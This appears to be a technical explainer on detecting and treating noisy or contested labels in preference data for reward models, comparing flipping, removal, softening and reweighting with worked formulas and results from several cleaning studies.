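The method also assumes that a pair with a high margin is settled, but reward models often give contested pairs high margins too. Many of these pairs would therefore keep their AI label without a person seeing them, and some would have their label reversed automatically. A developer who wants to find contested pairs could still use margins to direct most of the human effort, but should spend some of it on randomly chosen pairs with high margins. The developer should also get several labels for each selected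 pair and have a person read the pairs with the most negative margins before reversing any labels.

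## What to do with the flagged pairs

A developer with a list of flagged pairs can remove them, flip their labels, soften the labels, reduce the pairs' weight in training, or collect more labels and keep them all. One formula covers all five treatments. If m is the reward margin for the label as recorded, the loss for a pair becomes

$$L = -a \log \sigma(m) - b \log \sigma(-m)$$

where a is the weight on the recorded label and b is the weight on the opposite one.

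| Treatment | a | b | Best margin if the pair stood alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as it is | 1 | 0 | No upper limit |
| Remove | 0 | 0 | None |
| Flip | 0 | 1 | No lower limit |
| Soften by α | 1 − α | α | log((1 − α)/α) |
| Reduce weight to w | w | 0 | No upper limit |
| Keep every rater's label | Share who agree with the recorded label | Share who disagree | Log of the ratio between the shares |

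Flipping a wrong label is appropriate when someone has established which reply is better, for instance because the original rater said they misclicked. Removing the pair is safer when the label is wrong but the opposite label may be no better. If a fact check finds errors in both explanations of the Electoral College, flipping the label would only train the model to prefer a different error.

Softening the label suits a pair that is a close call. With α at 0.5 the best margin is zero, which seems right for the two questions about running. If that pair were removed, the rest of the data would determine the margin instead. Mild softening has less effect than one might expect, since the best margin is still 2.20 with α at 0.1.

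Some datasets record how strongly raters preferred a reply, and developers have used these ratings to set the weights. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two such schemes. One gives the recorded label a weight of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65, depending on the strength of the preference, and the other multiplies the whole loss by 3, 2 or 1. The first scheme sets a target for the margin, from 2.94 at a weight of 0.95 down to 0.62 at 0.65, while the second changes only how much each pair affects training. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick these numbers by intuition. Their own method learns the boundaries between strength levels from the data.

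Reducing a pair's weight makes sense when nobody has been able to resolve its label. At a weight of 0.25, four such pairs count as much as one ordinary pair, so pairs with better-supported labels can outweigh them.

Contested pairs need every rater's label, because cleaning them distorts the learned preference even when it only removes data. Suppose 100 similar pairs have 70 labels for reply A and 30 for reply B, all sincere. The reward margin that best fits these labels is log(70/30), or 0.85. If a detector removes half of the minority's labels, the margin rises to 1.54, and if the developer flips that half instead, it rises to 1.73. If all 30 are removed, the margin has no upper limit, and the reward model learns that everybody prefers A.

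### Flipping a list with many false alarms

Zhu and colleagues had people reread comments that their neighbour check had flagged, and 41.5% of the labels turned out to be wrong. At that rate, flipping 1,000 flagged labels would correct 415 and make 585 wrong, leaving 170 more errors than before. Removing them would eliminate the 415 errors but also discard 585 correct labels. Flipping a whole list reduces errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong.

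A developer can still flip the labels in part of a list. In the same data, reviewers agreed with 73 of the 97 proposed changes from "toxic" to "non-toxic", so flipping only those would have corrected 73 labels and introduced 24 errors. Preference pairs can't be divided by the direction of the change in this way, but a developer can check a sample from the most suspicious end of the list and flip the labels there if enough of the sampled labels are wrong.

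In the worked example of a checking protocol, 1,000 flagged preference pairs would contain about 300 wrong labels, 200 close calls, 150 contested pairs and 350 sound labels. Flipping them all would correct the 300 wrong labels but make the 350 sound ones wrong. It would also reverse sincere preferences in the 150 contested pairs and would not improve the 200 close calls.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

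*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, using a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Two methods use GPT-4o as a judge, and two use the average margin of eight models trained on the dataset itself. Four use a committee of six public reward models; some of these act on a pair when most of the models reject its label, and others only when all six do. The remaining five use rules of thumb about quality, such as prompt complexity.

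After each cleaning, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the new model's replies. The table gives the average scores for nine of the methods. Scores can be compared within a column but not across columns.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
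|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of the committee rejects: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the committee rejects: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole committee rejects: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee rejects: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o rejects: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o rejects: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
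| Lowest margins: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest margins: flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that most of the committee rejects was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Across all 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning raised the score in only 22 of 52 cases. With the same detector, removing the flagged pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons.

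To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee's majority had rejected and 50 that it had not. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The replies were generic or invented, so the model could learn little from either label. Some of the rejected labels were correct, so flipping them introduced errors.

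The results for PKU-SafeRLHF don't fit this explanation well. The pairs that the whole committee rejects are a subset of those that most of it rejects, and their labels should be the most likely to be wrong. Yet removing only this subset cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the larger set raised it to 8.48. Two other reward models also scored the model trained without the subset far lower, so the drop isn't specific to one scorer. The drop remains unexplained, and it makes the 8.48 weaker evidence for removal in general.

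Small differences in the table probably mean little. When Yeh and Li removed the lowest-margin 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of HH-RLHF pairs, the scores were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06. This variation looks more like chance than an effect of the amount removed. For the two margin methods, the table shows the best score across such settings, which slightly overstates their performance.

GPT-4o also compared replies from the models trained on cleaned and original data, and Yeh and Li report how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied. A rate above 50% does not necessarily mean that cleaning improved the model, because two equally good models that tie 30% of the time each win or tie 65% of the time. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the lowest margins gave a win-or-tie rate of 68%, although the average score fell.

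None of the 13 methods checks for conflicting labels among neighbours in representation space, so the benchmark does not show how well a neighbour check would have worked. Its scores also cannot show whether cleaning removed minority preferences. If 30% of raters prefer short answers and the committee rejects their labels, the trained model will write longer answers for everybody, and a reward model or GPT-4o judge that favours long answers will score it higher. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they cannot measure how many bad pairs each method finds or how many good ones it discards.

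### Better results from flipping and softening

Wang and colleagues had more success with flipping, using the margins of their ten reward models on HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model with flipped labels for the suspect pairs and another with softened labels. They also tried an adaptive margin, which asks the model to separate the two replies by as much as the ensemble did on average:

$$L = -\log \sigma(m - \hat\mu)$$

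For the pair about studying for a test, the ensemble's mean margin μ̂ is −5.86. If the new model has the same margin, the gradient of the loss with respect to that margin has magnitude 0.997 under the ordinary loss and 0.5 under the adaptive version. The adaptive margin therefore also reduces the influence of suspect labels.

The researchers then used these reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The language model drifted rapidly and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model or the adaptive margin alone, but steadily with flipped or softened labels. In evaluations by GPT-4, the new reward models led to clearly less harmful replies and a smaller gain in helpfulness.

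In PrefCleanBench, by contrast, flipping the lowest-margin labels in HH-RLHF lowered the score from 6.00 to 5.25. The two experiments used different training methods, numbers of flipped labels and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Flipping the labels that most of the committee rejected raised the HH-RLHF score to 7.01, so the choice of pairs matters at least as much as what is done with them. Wang and colleagues write that flipping and softening help "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data".

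Softening can also help when nothing is wrong with the labels, so a gain from softening doesn't show that the labels were bad. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, a sign that it was learning superficial patterns. Softening the labels improved the results.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

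Instead of treating a fixed list, some methods decide during training how far to trust each label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair has one true label and that each rater has a reliability η, the probability that a label from that rater is right. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded choice. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the label is right:

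$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The method sets a = w and b = 1 − w in the label's loss. It then moves its estimate of the rater's reliability towards the average w of that rater's labels, and repeats both steps with the next batch of pairs.

For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, the effect is as follows.

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Probability that the label is right | Pull on the margin, ordinary training | Pull on the margin, RE-PO |
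|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The labels that the model rates least likely have the most influence in ordinary training and almost none in RE-PO. In RE-PO, a suspect label never pushes training towards the other reply if its rater is right more than half the time. Cao and colleagues write that a very low w turns training towards the other reply, but the label's influence is w − p, and w is larger than p for any such rater.

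AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare a model's replies with reference replies. The win rates here are adjusted for length. On pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, RE-PO raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 28.5% with ordinary DPO to 35.5%, and Llama-3-8B's from 40.8% to 44.1%. For both models, it also improved on the ordinary versions of three other training methods. Mistral-7B's seven-point gain depends on a good starting value for the reliability. That result used 0.9, but with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 the win rate was about 31%, a gain of less than three points.

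These pairs had no rater identities, so the method treated all labels as coming from one rater. MultiPref identifies its 227 raters, and on that dataset RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The method also found a group of raters whose labels it rated as much less reliable than the rest.

That last finding is worrying, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in MultiPref to taste. A rater who consistently prefers short answers will often disagree with a model that has learned to favour long ones, which lowers the rater's estimated reliability, η. When the model is undecided, a label's influence is η − 0.5, so a rater with a reliability of 0.6 has a quarter of the influence of one with 0.9. The lower weight applies to all of the rater's labels, including those where the rater caught a factual error.

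Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the chance of a wrong label depend on the pair instead of the rater. They call the probability of a flipped label ε and use the loss

$$L = -\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big)$$

A small model predicts ε from the lengths of the replies, how predictable their wording is, and the reward scores. If ε equals 1 − η, this loss has exactly the same effect on the margin as RE-PO. If ε is exactly one half, the pair has no influence. But ε can also exceed one half, and then the effect reverses and the method does flip the label.

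With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels deliberately flipped, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the method identified the better reply in 78.9% of test pairs, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO. But the researchers chose which labels to flip with a formula based on features of the replies, and the method is designed to detect errors of that kind. When they trained a smaller model, Pythia-1B, on UltraFeedback without planting errors, the method raised its accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9% with the method and 67.0% without it. So there is little evidence that the method improves a model's replies when the labeling errors are real.

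*CleanRM* uses a few trusted labels to estimate how often labels flip. It works with likes and dislikes for single replies, and finds error rates that make the corrected labels match the trusted labels of replies with similar representations. It then changes the loss to cancel the errors on average. For preference pairs with the same flip rate ε in both directions, the weights would be

$$a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

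When ε is 0.2, a is 1.33 and b is −0.33. Suppose A is truly better. The label is then A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The total weight on A is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the total weight on B is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, so on average the model learns as if every label were right.

Softening and this correction both address suspected label errors, but softening reduces each label's weight by α, while the correction increases it by ε/(1 − 2ε). That increase is 0.33 when ε is 0.2 and 2 when ε is 0.4. The correction relies on the right labels to outweigh the wrong ones, so it needs plenty of data and a good estimate of ε. It could easily make things worse on a short list of suspect pairs.

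SelectiveRM excludes ratings that clash with predictions for similar replies, but developers have to estimate what share to exclude. Pan and colleagues found that it worked best when this share roughly matched the share of labels they had corrupted. Developers working with real labels don't know how many are wrong.

All these methods assume there is a true label to recover. *CleanRM* gives an example in which one reply offers practical help and the other offers empathy. It calls both replies appropriate, but counts a preference for empathy as noise if the "true preference" favours practical help. If people really differ on this, the method will change labels that were not wrong.

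### How much corruption a reward model tolerates

A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is a weak test of whether cleaning its training data helped, because accuracy can fall only slightly even when many training labels are wrong. Wu swapped randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF's training data and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average margin on test pairs halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. But the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, it fell by 17.4 points to about chance.

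The Bradley-Terry formula explains the gap between the two measures. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, so the best margin is log 4, or 1.39. Swapping 30% of the labels at random lowers A's share to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, and the best margin to 0.49. The margin shrinks by almost two thirds, but A still scores higher, so the model's prediction doesn't change.

A smaller margin isn't harmful in itself, because it may reflect less reliable labels. Changes in the ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model reversed the uncorrupted model's ranking on 11% of test pairs, although its accuracy barely changed. With 30% swapped, it reversed the ranking on 20%.

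Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. As corruption increased, the chosen replies scored lower under the uncorrupted model, until at 50% they scored no better than random picks. Yet every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

Wang and colleagues got a better model by flipping low-margin labels, but when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins in the same dataset, the signal almost disappeared. Swapping the 30% with the highest margins weakened it much less. The two studies used different reward models and test labels, but the conflict is a good reason to try flipping on a small scale first.

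A developer checking a cleaned dataset may see only a small change in accuracy even when many labels have changed. If cleaning reversed the effect of 10% random corruption, accuracy might rise by less than a point. Sampling error alone is about one point either way on HH-RLHF's 8,552 test pairs. Errors in the test labels shrink the measured difference further. If 20% of them are wrong at random, a rise in true accuracy from 80% to 85% appears as a rise from 68% to 71%.

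Cleaning the test set with the same detector makes the comparison worse because it removes the pairs on which a similar model would fail. It is better to keep a test set that people have checked and no detector has filtered, and to report results for contested pairs separately. Those results should measure how well the model predicts the split, since a model can get high accuracy by siding with the majority. It is also useful to check whether scores correlate with length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation was 0.16 for the clean model, while the rank correlation reached 0.39 for the model trained on half-swapped labels. The second model relied on length because it had nothing else to learn.

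### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional reward models predict a spread of scores for each reply, so unlike models that predict a single score, they can distinguish a pair of near-equal replies from a contested pair that splits raters evenly. Zhang and colleagues trained one that predicts an average and a standard deviation. A gap of less than 0.5 between the two replies' scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant preference. The model learns from every rater's label how often each outcome occurs.

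Suppose two replies both have an average score of 3, and their scores vary independently. If both standard deviations are 0.2, about 92% of raters should call the pair a tie. If both are 1.5, only 19% should call it a tie, and 24% should significantly prefer each reply.

Zhang and colleagues find contested pairs by looking for a small gap between the averages and large standard deviations. A second model, trained on HelpSteer2, predicts how likely raters are to give a reply each score from 1 to 5. A reply counts as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

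The AUC measures how well each model separated pairs on which raters had strong, opposite preferences from pairs on which they agreed. On MultiPref, it rose from 0.458 with an ordinary reward model to 0.615 with the average-and-spread model. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.489 to 0.648 with the model that predicts each score. The average-and-spread model also predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary models did.

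The gains start from roughly chance level, however, and an AUC of 0.65 is still low. Suppose 15% of pairs are contested and the model's divisiveness scores roughly follow two bell curves, one for contested pairs and one for the rest. To catch half of the contested pairs, a developer would have to flag about 30% of the uncontested ones, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged pairs would be contested. That may be good enough to choose pairs for extra labels, but not to decide automatically which labels to keep.

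### One model for people who disagree

Even a perfect description of disagreement leaves open how a single language model should respond. Ordinary training mostly follows the majority, and does so more firmly than the raters' split would justify. Xu and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal result of training with a drift penalty of strength β. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the trained model's odds are

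$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

When raters prefer A by three to one, the best margin is log 3. With β at 1, the model would also write A three times as often as B. With β at 0.1, the value Yeh and Li used, the odds of A over B become 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. Real training doesn't reach these odds, but it moves toward them, and the quarter of people who prefer B will hardly ever see it.

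Following the majority can be reasonable when little is at stake, as with the layout of a list, and the model has no information about the user. It works less well when the minority cares much more than the majority, because counting choices ignores how much each person gains or loses.

The natural response to an underspecified prompt, such as a request to act as a PostgreSQL server, is to ask the user for clarification. Answering questions takes time, so a model that always asks would be tiresome. The model can instead cover several readings in one reply. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave such replies an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for replies that asked a question. A developer who relies on that judge will teach the model not to ask, regardless of what users would prefer.

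For requests where people disagree about safety, a developer could have the model refuse whenever any rater thinks it should. This rule is consistent, but it becomes stricter as raters are added. If 5% of people object to answering a request, one rater will trigger a refusal 5% of the time and a panel of ten will trigger one 40% of the time. A threshold such as "refuse if a fifth of raters object" avoids this, though someone still has to choose and defend the threshold.

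AI judges can also penalize this policy. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark based on real user requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the reply that complied. The researchers recommend leaving such prompts out of general tests of ability.

Personalising suits matters that affect only the user, such as length, format and technical level. The simplest way to do it is with a setting that the user controls. Learning tastes from past choices is harder. In the LoRe experiment, even the better personalised version predicted new choices only slightly more accurately than a shared reward model. Personalising is a poor way to handle requests that could harm somebody else, or factual disputes, where it would tell people what they already believe.

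### From diagnosis to treatment

Once people have judged a flagged pair again and looked at their reasons, its diagnosis suggests a treatment.

| Diagnosis | Treatment | a | b | What the language model should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, and the other reply is clearly better | Flip | 0 | 1 | Give the better reply |
| Wrong label, and neither reply is a good model | Remove | 0 | 0 | Learn from other pairs |
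| Close call | Soften | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either reply will do |
| Contested pair | Keep every rater's label | Share for the recorded choice | Share against it | Ask, personalise or apply a stated rule |
| Sound label | Leave as it is | 1 | 0 | Give the chosen reply |
| Unresolved, or nobody has checked it | Reduce the weight until somebody has | For example, 0.5 | 0 | No change yet |

For a contested pair, the shares should come from the new raters' first judgments. The original label is a biased sample because the detector flagged the pair for having an unusual label. Repeat judgments should not count as extra votes, since the protocol retests only one rater from each side.

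The developer should never overwrite the original label. The weights a and b can go in separate columns, so that setting them back to 1 and 0 undoes any treatment. Each flagged pair also needs a record of

- the full text of the prompt and both replies, with the order in which the rater saw them
- every label and strength rating, with a code for the rater and the date
- the detector's score and threshold, the model and layer that supplied the representations, and the neighbours that voted
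- the new raters' choices and reasons, the fact check, and the verdict
- the treatment, who approved it, and the version of the dataset in which it took effect.

The raw ratings matter because the process that turns them into labels can be faulty. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only months after the dataset's release, by reading the data. Fixing it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of all examples.

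Summarizing the removed labels by rater, language and subject would help show whether cleaning has affected one group more than others. If one rater lost 40% of their labels and the average rater lost 5%, somebody should read that rater's reasons before the next training run. Restoring a label does not change a reward model already trained without it, so the developer also needs to record which dataset version each model was trained on.
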